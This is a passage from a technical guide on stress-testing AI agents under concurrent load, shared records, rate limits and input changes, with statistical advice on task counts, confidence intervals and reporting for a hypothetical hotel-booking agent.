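With 8 requests running at once, the first token took 2.1 seconds on average. At 35.8 tokens per second, the remaining 42.9 seconds allowed about 1,500 tokens. With 56 requests, the first token took 10 seconds on average, and the remaining time allowed only about 600 tokens, less than half of the 1,260 in the median answer with reasoning. Answers without reasoning had seven tokens, so the slower generation hardly affected them.

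Simultaneous bursts strain the system more than ordinary traffic does. In an earlier trial, up to 56 simulated laboratories sending requests in the normal course of work, without reasoning, did not fully load the GPU. The 1.4% shows how little warning total output gives, but it is not a forecast for a normal day.

Delays add up over an agent's steps. At the average waits in the table, twenty model calls would take 13 minutes on the quiet server and 29 on the busy one. With a 20-minute limit, the same agent would finish on the quiet server but run out of time on the busy one, even if it made no mistakes.

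Testers need to score correctness and punctuality together for each run, because multiplying their separate averages can give a badly wrong result. Barazandeh and colleagues showed this in another experiment, with Claude Haiku 5.5 and a deadline of 2.1 seconds. They scored each answer by how much it improved on automatic rejection, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns about 1. With reasoning enabled, the average answer gained 0.16 and 45% arrived on time, which suggests a delivered gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. On-time answers, nearly all of which involved no reasoning, gained only 0.05 on average, while late ones gained 0.25, so the deadline removed most of the value.

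### Rate-limit errors and dropped connections

Providers limit how many requests an account can make per minute and reject any beyond that. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared one account and one network gateway. Three failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens.

The researchers then simulated a provider that allowed 50 requests a minute. All the agents succeeded when five ran at once, but all failed when ten did. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. Many real scaffolds retry, so real failure rates are probably lower.

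Limiting the number of simultaneous requests still left nine of the 11 agents failing in a scenario modeled on the original incident. One reason may be that, by Little's law, five requests in progress, each lasting three seconds, amount to 100 requests a minute, twice a limit of 50 a minute. Retrying rejected model requests after increasing delays was the most effective single measure. Such a retry changes no records, unlike a repeated refund.

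A tester should log rate-limit errors separately from the agent's mistakes but still count the affected runs as failures. The simulated customers and any judge model need an account separate from the agent's. Otherwise their requests will use up part of the agent's allowance and cause errors that customers would never see.

### Cache eviction in long sessions

The server keeps its earlier calculations for each agent in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the agent's whole history again at every step. When memory runs short, the server usually discards the data it has least recently used. An agent that is waiting for a tool isn't using its cache, so that cache is likely to be discarded. If it is, the server has to process the agent's entire history again when the tool result arrives, which can push another agent's cache out of memory.

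Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that this recomputation took 49% of the total time in one large run of DeepSeek-V3 agents. Their controller, also called CONCUR, limits how many agents are active. The table shows how long a batch of agents took to finish and how often the server found the text it needed in the cache.

| Agents | Time, no limit | Time, CONCUR | Cache hits, no limit | Cache hits, CONCUR |
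|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 873 s | 521 s | 80% | 96% |
| 32 | 1,226 s | 1,018 s | 78% | 94% |
| 40 | 3,877 s | 2,043 s | 35% | 73% |

(The paper lists the times under 16 GPUs and the hit rates under 8, although it describes the setups as the same.)

Without a limit, going from 32 agents to 40 added 25% more work but made the batch take more than three times as long. A test that stopped at 32 agents would not have revealed this slowdown.

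CONCUR limits how many agents run at once, rather than how many requests, because an agent's history has to stay in memory between its requests. Under a request limit, all the agents can still take turns, and each turn may evict another agent's history. With 256 Qwen3-32B agents on eight GPUs, a request limit increased the total time from 1,480 to 2,049 seconds, while CONCUR reduced it to 362 seconds.

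The controller also adjusts its limit as the agents' histories grow. It admits two more agents when the cache is less than 20% full. It halves the number of agents when the cache is more than 50% full and fewer than 20% of lookups succeed. On two GPUs, adjusting the limit this way was 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast as using fixed limits between 30 and 128 agents.

However, the rule is sensitive to its settings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the 20% admission threshold to 10%, the run on eight GPUs took 2,894 seconds, about twice as long as with no limit. Running the agents in batches, a simpler method, might do nearly as well in some cases. If a team ran 32 of the 40 DeepSeek agents first and the other eight afterward, the two batches would take at most 2,099 seconds without CONCUR, assuming that eight agents take no longer than sixteen. The study measured speed and cache use, not whether the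 agents did their tasks correctly. A limit that a tester chooses using short tasks may be too high for long ones, and the resulting timeouts would look like agent failures.

### Two agents that overwrite each other's update

The effects described so far can occur even if every run has its own records. When runs share records, agents can also interfere with each other, even if the server is working perfectly. Suppose a hotel has ten rooms left and two agents each sell one.

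| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Books a room and writes 9 | | 9 |
| 4 | | Books a room and writes 9 | 9 |

The hotel has sold two rooms but the count has fallen by one, so it will eventually sell a room it doesn't have. Database engineers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the underlying race as two agents reading the same version of a record and both saving changes, with neither rereading it after the first save. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, reproduced a silent lost update that users had reported in deer-flow, a ByteDance agent application.

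Ordinary end-state checks would miss the error. Each task alone should reduce the count from 10 to 9, and the final count is 9, so both runs pass. If the agents had worked correctly, the count would be 8 and both runs would fail. A shared test therefore needs a goal state for the whole group of runs.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with the rule that the final records must match the result of running the agents one after the other, in either order. For the two bookings, both orders leave a count of 8. If two customers want the last room, the orders give different results, and the test should accept either one.

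The rule becomes impractical with many agents, because ten agents can run in about 3.6 million orders. The tester can instead check conditions that hold in every order, such as

rooms available + rooms booked = total rooms

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks designed to make agents conflict, with ten trials per pair. When the agents ran together without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. Because the conflicts were deliberate, this figure doesn't estimate how often agents conflict in ordinary work. The researchers had to write the second task in each pair themselves, since tasks in the two benchmarks they used never compete for the same object. A tester who runs a standard benchmark at high concurrency will therefore probably see no lost updates, whatever the agent does.

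The hotel can prevent the lost update by changing the tool. If the tool subtracts one from the current count instead of writing a number the agent supplies, the count ends at 8. Each request needs an identifier so that a retry doesn't subtract again. Alternatively, the tool can attach a version number to the count and reject any write based on an old version. Agent B would then have to read the count again, get 9 and write 8.

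Neither fix helps when an agent reads one record and writes another. In an example from Khan, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight reservation. The user then moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent books the flight for the 14th. The reservation is wrong even though no agent has overwritten anybody's work. The flight tool could catch this by rechecking the trip record just before booking.

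Locking every record an agent has read would also prevent these errors, but agents read widely and take minutes to finish, so they would hold many locks for a long time. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, agents that used locks deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents run in sequence. Their own system instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets it repair its plan. Agents using this system finished 1.4 times as fast as agents run in sequence, though they misjudged the notification in five of 100 trials.

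The time between reading and writing largely determines the risk. If other agents change a record u times a minute on average, at random moments, and an agent writes g minutes after reading, the chance that its information is out of date is

1 − exp(−u × g)

If other agents change the count once every ten minutes on average, the chance that a change falls between an agent's read and its write is 5% for a gap of 30 seconds and 39% for a gap of five minutes. Heavy load raises this chance because more agents make changes and a slower server lengthens the gap. A lost update may therefore first appear when the server is busy, although the fault is in how the tool writes the count.

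### A procedure for separating the causes

The tester first has to know how each task turns out without load, then add simultaneous runs and shared records separately.

1. Run every task alone, several times, with its own copy of the records.
2. Run the same tasks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in progress at once, each still with its own copy. Any drop must come from the model server, the provider's limits or the tester's own equipment.
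3. Put all the tasks on one shared copy and run them one at a time. This shows whether they affect each other even without overlapping, for example because an early task books the last room.
4. Run them on the shared copy at the same limits as in step 2.
5. Start runs at a fixed arrival rate and raise it until the queue keeps growing. Measure each customer's wait from arrival, not from the start of the run.

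At each level, the tester should report the share of runs that were correct, the share that were both correct and on time, the median wait, and the wait that 5% of runs exceed. When runs share records, a run counts as correct only if its own booking is right and the shared totals it affected add up. Steps 3 and 4 need some tasks that touch the same records and some that don't.

Suppose the hotel agent gives these invented results:

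| | One at a time | 32 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Own records | 80% correct | 77% correct |
| Shared records | 79% correct | 65% correct |

When 32 agents run at once, performance drops by 3 percentage points if each run has its own records and by 14 if they share them. About 11 points of the larger drop therefore come from interference between agents, and a faster server would recover few of them. The 3-point drop could be due to chance unless the tester has run each task many times.

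The equipment has to stay the same throughout, and 32 test environments sharing one computer may run out of memory. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) describes a schedule for testing servers at eight load levels, from 5 to 1,000 users, with five repeats of each. Each repeat begins with a 30-second warm-up that doesn't count toward the results. But all 40 runs for a given context size use the same server, with the levels in sequence, so a gradual change in the server could look like an effect of load. Repeating the single-run baseline at the end would reveal such a change.

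### What a low limit cannot reveal

Good results at a low limit are weak evidence of good results at higher ones, because some failures begin abruptly. The simulated coding agents went from no failures to complete failure between 5 and 10 at once, and the DeepSeek cache collapsed between 32 and 40. A curve fitted to results at the lower levels would not have predicted either failure.

Rare conflicts are also hard to catch at a low limit, because the number of pairs of agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of a conflict, and conflicts occur independently, the chance of at least one conflict is 1% with five agents and 71% with 50.

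Even a limit equal to the expected load is too low, because Little's law gives only the average number of runs in progress. If customers arrive independently and that average is 50, at least 65 runs will be in progress about 2% of the time, or roughly half an hour a day. The tester should raise the load well past 50 runs, then bring the arrival rate back down to see how long the queue takes to clear.

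## Planning a combined test suite

Every comparison with a baseline requires runs, so a team limited to 10,000 has to decide how many tasks to write, how often to repeat each one and which stresses to combine. These choices determine how small a drop from the baseline the suite can detect and which requests its results apply to.

### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

Suppose a tester runs 20 hotel tasks 20 times each. The 400 results precisely measure how the agent does on those 20 tasks, but they are only 20 pieces of evidence about the requests other customers will make. The agent might always fail a twenty-first task, and repeating the first 20 would not reveal that.

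Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express this as a formula. If the M tasks are a random sample of possible requests and each runs N times, then

variance of the average = (B + W ÷ N) ÷ M

where B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average run-to-run variance within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

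They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing the tasks' true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 48.25%. Treating all 400 runs as separate evidence gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. To calculate a correct interval, a tester works out each task's success rate and the standard deviation s of those M rates:

95% interval = average ± t × s ÷ √M

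For 20 tasks, t is 2.09, so the interval runs from 33% to 64%. The incorrect method gives 43% to 53%. Under the simulation's assumptions, unlimited runs would lower the expected standard error only from 6.8 points to 6.5, while doubling the number of tasks would lower it to 4.8.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which this removes the run-to-run variance but triples the variance between questions, because the model then always passes or always fails each question.

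Tasks can also be too similar to count separately. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. If a tester creates 200 hotel tasks by putting five customers' details into each of 40 templates, the standard error calculation should use the 40 template averages.

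The results also apply only to the scaffold tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold reliably, but often ranked the underlying models poorly. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have improved the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the benchmarks used so few scaffolds.

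### What 20 successes in 20 runs allow

If an agent's failure rate on a task is f, it passes 20 runs in a row with probability (1 − f)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

A perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure on about one run in seven. At that rate, pass^20 is 5%. The usual standard-error formula gives zero here, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not prove certainty.

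| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If all 299 runs repeat one task, the bound covers only that task. To show that the agent issues double refunds on fewer than 1% of requests, the tester needs 299 different refund requests, each run once.

Five runs are too few for an unbiased estimate of pass^20, the probability that 20 runs all succeed. The average of any estimate from five runs is a polynomial in the success rate p of degree at most 5, so it can't equal p²⁰ for every p. Raising the observed rate to the 20th power gives an estimate of 100% for five successes but only about 1% for four.

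### Pairing and a 3-point difference

The stressed runs should use the same tasks as the baseline. The tester subtracts each task's baseline success rate from its rate under stress, then applies the interval formula to those differences. This removes most of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others.

Comparing two versions task by task can give a much smaller standard error than treating their results as unrelated. In Milletarì and Kundu's results, two versions of Qwen3.8-27B passed 64.0% and 67.9% of runs on 98 retail tasks, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If those results were unrelated, the 3.9-point difference would have a standard error of 5.9 points. The published standard error for the task-by-task difference is 0.8 points. Run-to-run noise alone would produce that figure, so it applies only to those 98 tasks. An interval for new tasks would be wider,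 because the difference also varies from task to task.

Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K_A + σ_B² ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level. Here ω² is the variance between tasks of the true difference, σ² is the run-to-run variance in each condition, and K is the number of runs per task.

Miller's example calculates how many tasks are needed to detect a 3-point difference with no run-to-run noise. It sets ω² to 1/9 and gets 969 tasks, but the 1/9 is an arithmetic slip. Miller assumes that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions, which makes ω² 1/12 and the answer 727 tasks.

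Agents' results vary from run to run, and with the same even spread, the variance of this noise, σ², is 1/6 in each condition. The table also includes a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for a mild stress because the agent and the task stay the same.

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed, correlation 0.5 | Tasks needed, correlation 0.9 | Total runs, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
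| 1 | 3,634 | 3,053 | 6,106 |
| 5 | 1,309 | 727 | 7,270 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 437 | 8,740 |

Repeating each task lets a team write fewer tasks but increases the total number of runs. A team that can generate varied tasks automatically should favor more tasks, while one that writes them by hand should favor more runs of each task. A team can run a small pilot to measure the variances instead of assuming them.

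If the interval for a stress includes zero, the stress may still be harmful. To call it harmless, the tester should choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and require the whole interval to lie within that margin.

### How the capped ratio turns noise into a loss

Rabanser and colleagues cap the retained-accuracy ratio at 1, which makes a harmless stress appear to reduce accuracy slightly on average. The size of this apparent reduction depends on how noisy the measurement is.

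Capping the measured ratio at 1 makes agents look more fragile in small tests than in large ones. If the ratio follows a bell curve around 1 with standard deviation s, its average after capping is about 1 − 0.4s. For a hotel agent with 80% accuracy and a standard error of 4 points in each condition, s is about 0.07, so the agent would appear to lose 3% of its accuracy under a harmless stress. With a standard error of 1 point, the apparent loss would be 0.7%.

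Averaging several capped ratios doesn't remove the bias, because every error has the same sign. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score averages three such ratios. A tester can avoid the bias by reporting the uncapped difference in percentage points, with its interval.

### *ReliabilityBench*

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) combines several stresses in one measure, the reliability surface R(k, ε, λ). This is pass^k averaged over tasks when the tester changes the wording to degree ε and injects faults at level λ. R(1, 0, 0) is ordinary pass@1.

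The test had 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. At ε = 0.1, the software swapped synonyms, date formats and the order of requirements. At ε = 0.2, it also added irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. At λ = 0.2, 15–20% of tool calls had a fault. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with two scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures.

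Each of the 20 tasks ran twice under every combination of three wording levels, two fault levels and two scaffolds, which makes 480 runs per model and 960 for the two models. A further 320 runs tested faults separately, for a total of 1,280.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. The separate fault test gave these results:

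| Fault | Successes in 80 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

The evidence for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most damage is weak. Timeouts and rate limits differ by four runs, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if all the runs were independent. The evidence that ReAct is more robust than Reflexion is similarly weak. At ε = 0.2 they differed by three runs out of 80, and ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, compared with 35 of 52 for Reflexion.

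The effect of wording has better support. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original wording and 141 at ε = 0.2, a gap too large to be explained by run-to-run noise. However, each task contributed eight runs at each level, so two tasks that nearly always failed under the new wording could account for all 14 lost successes. The published tables give only averages over tasks, so they don't show whether the loss was widespread or confined to a few tasks. GPT-4o's similar drop doesn't show whether the effect extends beyond a few tasks either, because it came from the same 20 tasks.

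The data don't support some of Gupta's other claims. Gupta writes that faults cause a steeper decline than wording changes, but each lowered ReAct's score by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10. Gupta also reports 84.0% for the two stresses combined, but that test had only 80 runs, or 40 pairs, and no whole number of runs or pairs gives that percentage.

Gupta also claims that pass@1 overstates reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest gap in the tables is between a pass@1 of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75.0%, for travel and shopping. The difference is 12.5 points, or 17% of the lower figure. No general correction factor could exist, because the gap depends on k.

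Wording and other input changes still affect recent models' scores. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors in one part of the input at a time. On average, the models lost 22% of their baseline score on professional tasks and 26% on tasks with many tools. On the professional tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.0% to 68.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 85.5% to 80.6%.

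The baseline is the weakest part of these comparisons. Each model had 300 altered runs per benchmark, but most of the baseline scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 tasks was run only once for the baseline. Any luck in those 25 runs affects every comparison. A tester whose c stresses share one baseline should give it about √c times as many runs as each stress, which minimizes run-to-run noise in the comparisons for a fixed total number of runs.

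### Testing stresses together

Stresses can make each other worse. An incomplete record may cause the agent to repeat its lookup, which lengthens both the context and the run. A busy server delays replies, which can lead to a second refund. In *AgentPerturb*, altered inputs raised the average number of tokens in one model's successful runs by 73%, but the median barely changed, so a few runs had become very long. Long runs are the most likely to reach a context limit or miss a deadline.

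The interaction between two stresses is how much the effect of one changes when the other is present. Suppose the hotel agent succeeds on 80% of baseline runs, 74% with padding, 72% with incomplete records and 55% with both. Padding lowers success by 6 points alone and by 17 when records are incomplete, so the interaction is 11 points. If we tested each stress separately and added the losses, we would expect 66% for the combination.

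A full factorial design tests every combination of stresses, with each stress either on or off. Four stresses make 2⁴ = 16 conditions, and each further stress doubles the number. The design is efficient because every run provides evidence about every stress. If a tester divides 1,600 runs equally among a baseline and four separate stresses, each comparison with the baseline has 320 runs on each side. With a factorial design, each comparison has 800 runs on each side, which makes the margin of error from run-to-run noise 37% smaller.

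However, that comparison measures the average effect of a stress when each of the other stresses is present in half the runs, not its effect under normal conditions. Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Evidence on how much interactions matter is mixed. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, such as planning and memory. For a small Llama model, the sum of the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation between combinations, and including interactions between pairs made predictions worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scaffold had little effect on safety scores on average, but its interaction with the choice of benchmark was 3.2 times as large. Both studies varied scaffolds rather than stresses. A reasonable compromise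 is to test each stress alone, then add the few combinations most likely to occur in service.

### A suite for the hotel-booking agent

This suite uses 200 independently written hotel tasks for stresses that don't change the correct result, and separate tasks for those that do.

| Condition | Tasks and runs | Total runs | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 × 10 | 2,000 | Correct end state, pass^10 |
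| 100,000 tokens of old bookings | 200 × 5 | 1,000 | Drop from baseline |
| Every record returned twice | 200 × 5 | 1,000 | Drop from baseline |
| First lookup incomplete, later ones complete | 200 × 5 | 1,000 | Drop from baseline, invented values |
| 32 runs at once, separate records | 200 × 5 | 1,000 | Drop from baseline, share correct and on time |
| Old bookings and incomplete first lookup | 200 × 5 | 1,000 | Interaction |
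| All four stresses | 200 × 5 | 1,000 | Drop from baseline |
| Conflicts, 40 resolvable and 40 not, in both orders | 80 × 2 × 5 | 800 | Correct-resolution and silent-choice rates |
| Refund reply lost, one refund due | 300 × 1 | 300 | Double-action rate |
| Refund reply lost, second refund also due | 100 × 1 | 100 | Missed-action rate |
| Every lookup incomplete | 40 × 5 | 200 | Honest reports, unchanged records |
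| 32 runs at once, shared records | 20 batches × 32 | 640 | Batches in which room totals add up |
| **Total** | | **10,040** | |

The baseline has twice as many runs as each stress because the suite tests four stresses separately. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same assumptions as before, the suite has an 80% chance of detecting a 5.1-point drop from one stress, or an interaction of about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point drop would take 582 tasks.

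Four comparisons at the 5% level have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the strongest evidence for the most significant result and less for each one after it. The correction raises the smallest drop the suite can reliably detect to about 6 points.

Padding accounts for much of the cost. If each run makes five requests to the model, the 3,000 padded runs add about 1.5 billion input tokens. A smaller team could test 50 tasks, running each task four times as a baseline and twice under each of the four stresses. That takes 600 runs but would reliably detect only drops of about 15 points or more.

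The suite itself also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of the same model, where no true difference exists, and includes changes with a known effect. The hotel team can compare the first five baseline runs of each task with the last five. It can also remove the booking reference from every source in a few trial runs. If the agent still passes, the end-state check is faulty.

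### When to stop

A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as a drop looks significant will raise too many false alarms. With five checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals may fail when the data determine the stopping point. It recommends confidence sequences, which are wider but stay valid however often the tester checks.

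The hotel team can use simpler rules, written down before the first run:

- Pause everything if more than 1% of baseline runs end in an infrastructure error, or if the two halves of the baseline differ significantly. Fix the fault and start again.
- Check each stress once, after two runs of every task. End that condition early only if the drop is significant at the 0.1% level. This single strict check barely affects the error rate of the final analysis.
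- End the double-refund test at the first double refund, because the agent can no longer show a rate below 1% with 300 runs. Change the tool or the scaffold before trying again, and report every attempt. An agent with a 1% rate has a 5% chance of passing each time, so repeating the test without a change would eventually produce a pass.
- Otherwise, finish the planned runs.

Software can also stop individual tasks once their results are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes such a system from the UK AI Security Institute. In nine tests, the system cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97%, and scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It requires a random task order and is less quick to stop when success rates fall below 1%, so that it doesn't miss rare successes. A stress test would need the same caution about rare failures. The nine tests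 used questions and writing tasks, so the reduction for agents may differ.

### What to report

*HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on physics tasks, treats the provider as part of the test conditions, because two providers may run the same advertised model differently. A report on the padding condition might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and provider | Full dated model name; accessed through the developer's own service |
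| Dates | December 7–11, 2026, with baseline and padded runs alternating |
| Scaffold | Version 3.2, with its prompt and tool definitions attached; compaction off |
| Temperature | Provider's default |
| Retries | Up to three for rejected model requests; none for tool calls or whole runs |
| Infrastructure errors | 18 provider timeouts, counted as failures |
| Excluded runs | 6, after the test computer crashed; all rerun |
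| Result | Baseline 80.4%, padded 74.1%, difference −6.3 points (95% interval −9.9 to −2.7) |

Retries and exclusions can both raise the reported success rate. If the scaffold reruns every failed attempt once, an agent with an 80% success rate on each task will appear to have 96%. If 720 of 1,000 stressed runs succeed and 50 end in infrastructure errors, the success rate is 72% with those 50 runs included and 76% without them. The tester should set the exclusion rule in advance, apply it equally to baseline and stressed runs, and publish the success rate with and without exclusions. The main result should include errors that customers would also encounter.

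The report should also disclose changes to the plan. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an effect that appeared under the planned scoring method but disappeared when the researchers compared the results with the correct answers. Reporting only one of the two scores would have misled readers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US standards agency, recommends publishing the variation between runs of each task as well as the average. With a table of successes per task and condition, readers can recalculate every interval and find the tasks that caused a drop.

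### One score or several minimum thresholds

A single score can hide a serious weakness. Robustness makes up a third of Rabanser and colleagues' overall score, and resistance to tool faults is a third of robustness, so it counts for only one-ninth of the total. If an agent went from handling every tool fault to failing every run with one, its overall score would fall by only 0.11.

The paper acknowledges part of this problem by keeping safety out of the average and treating it as a hard constraint, because good behavior in 99% of runs could otherwise hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. It also suggests minimum thresholds for moving an agent from a trial to full service, with stricter ones for agents that act without human review.

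For the hotel agent, a company might set these thresholds:

- It completes at least 75% of baseline runs correctly.
- No single stress lowers that rate by more than 10 points.
- It issues double refunds on fewer than 1% of the requests where a reply is lost.
- It asks before acting in at least 90% of unresolvable conflicts.

The whole confidence interval should meet each threshold, not just the measured value. With a margin of error of 3.6 points, a measured drop of 6.3 points from padding would barely meet the 10-point limit, because the interval's upper end is 9.9.

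Requiring an agent to meet every threshold helps keep out bad agents, but it can also reject good ones. If a good agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of eight thresholds, and the results are independent, it has only a 43% chance of meeting all eight. A company should therefore set few thresholds, choose them according to how much harm a failure would do, and run enough tests that a good agent is likely to pass. It can still use average scores to choose between agents that meet every threshold.
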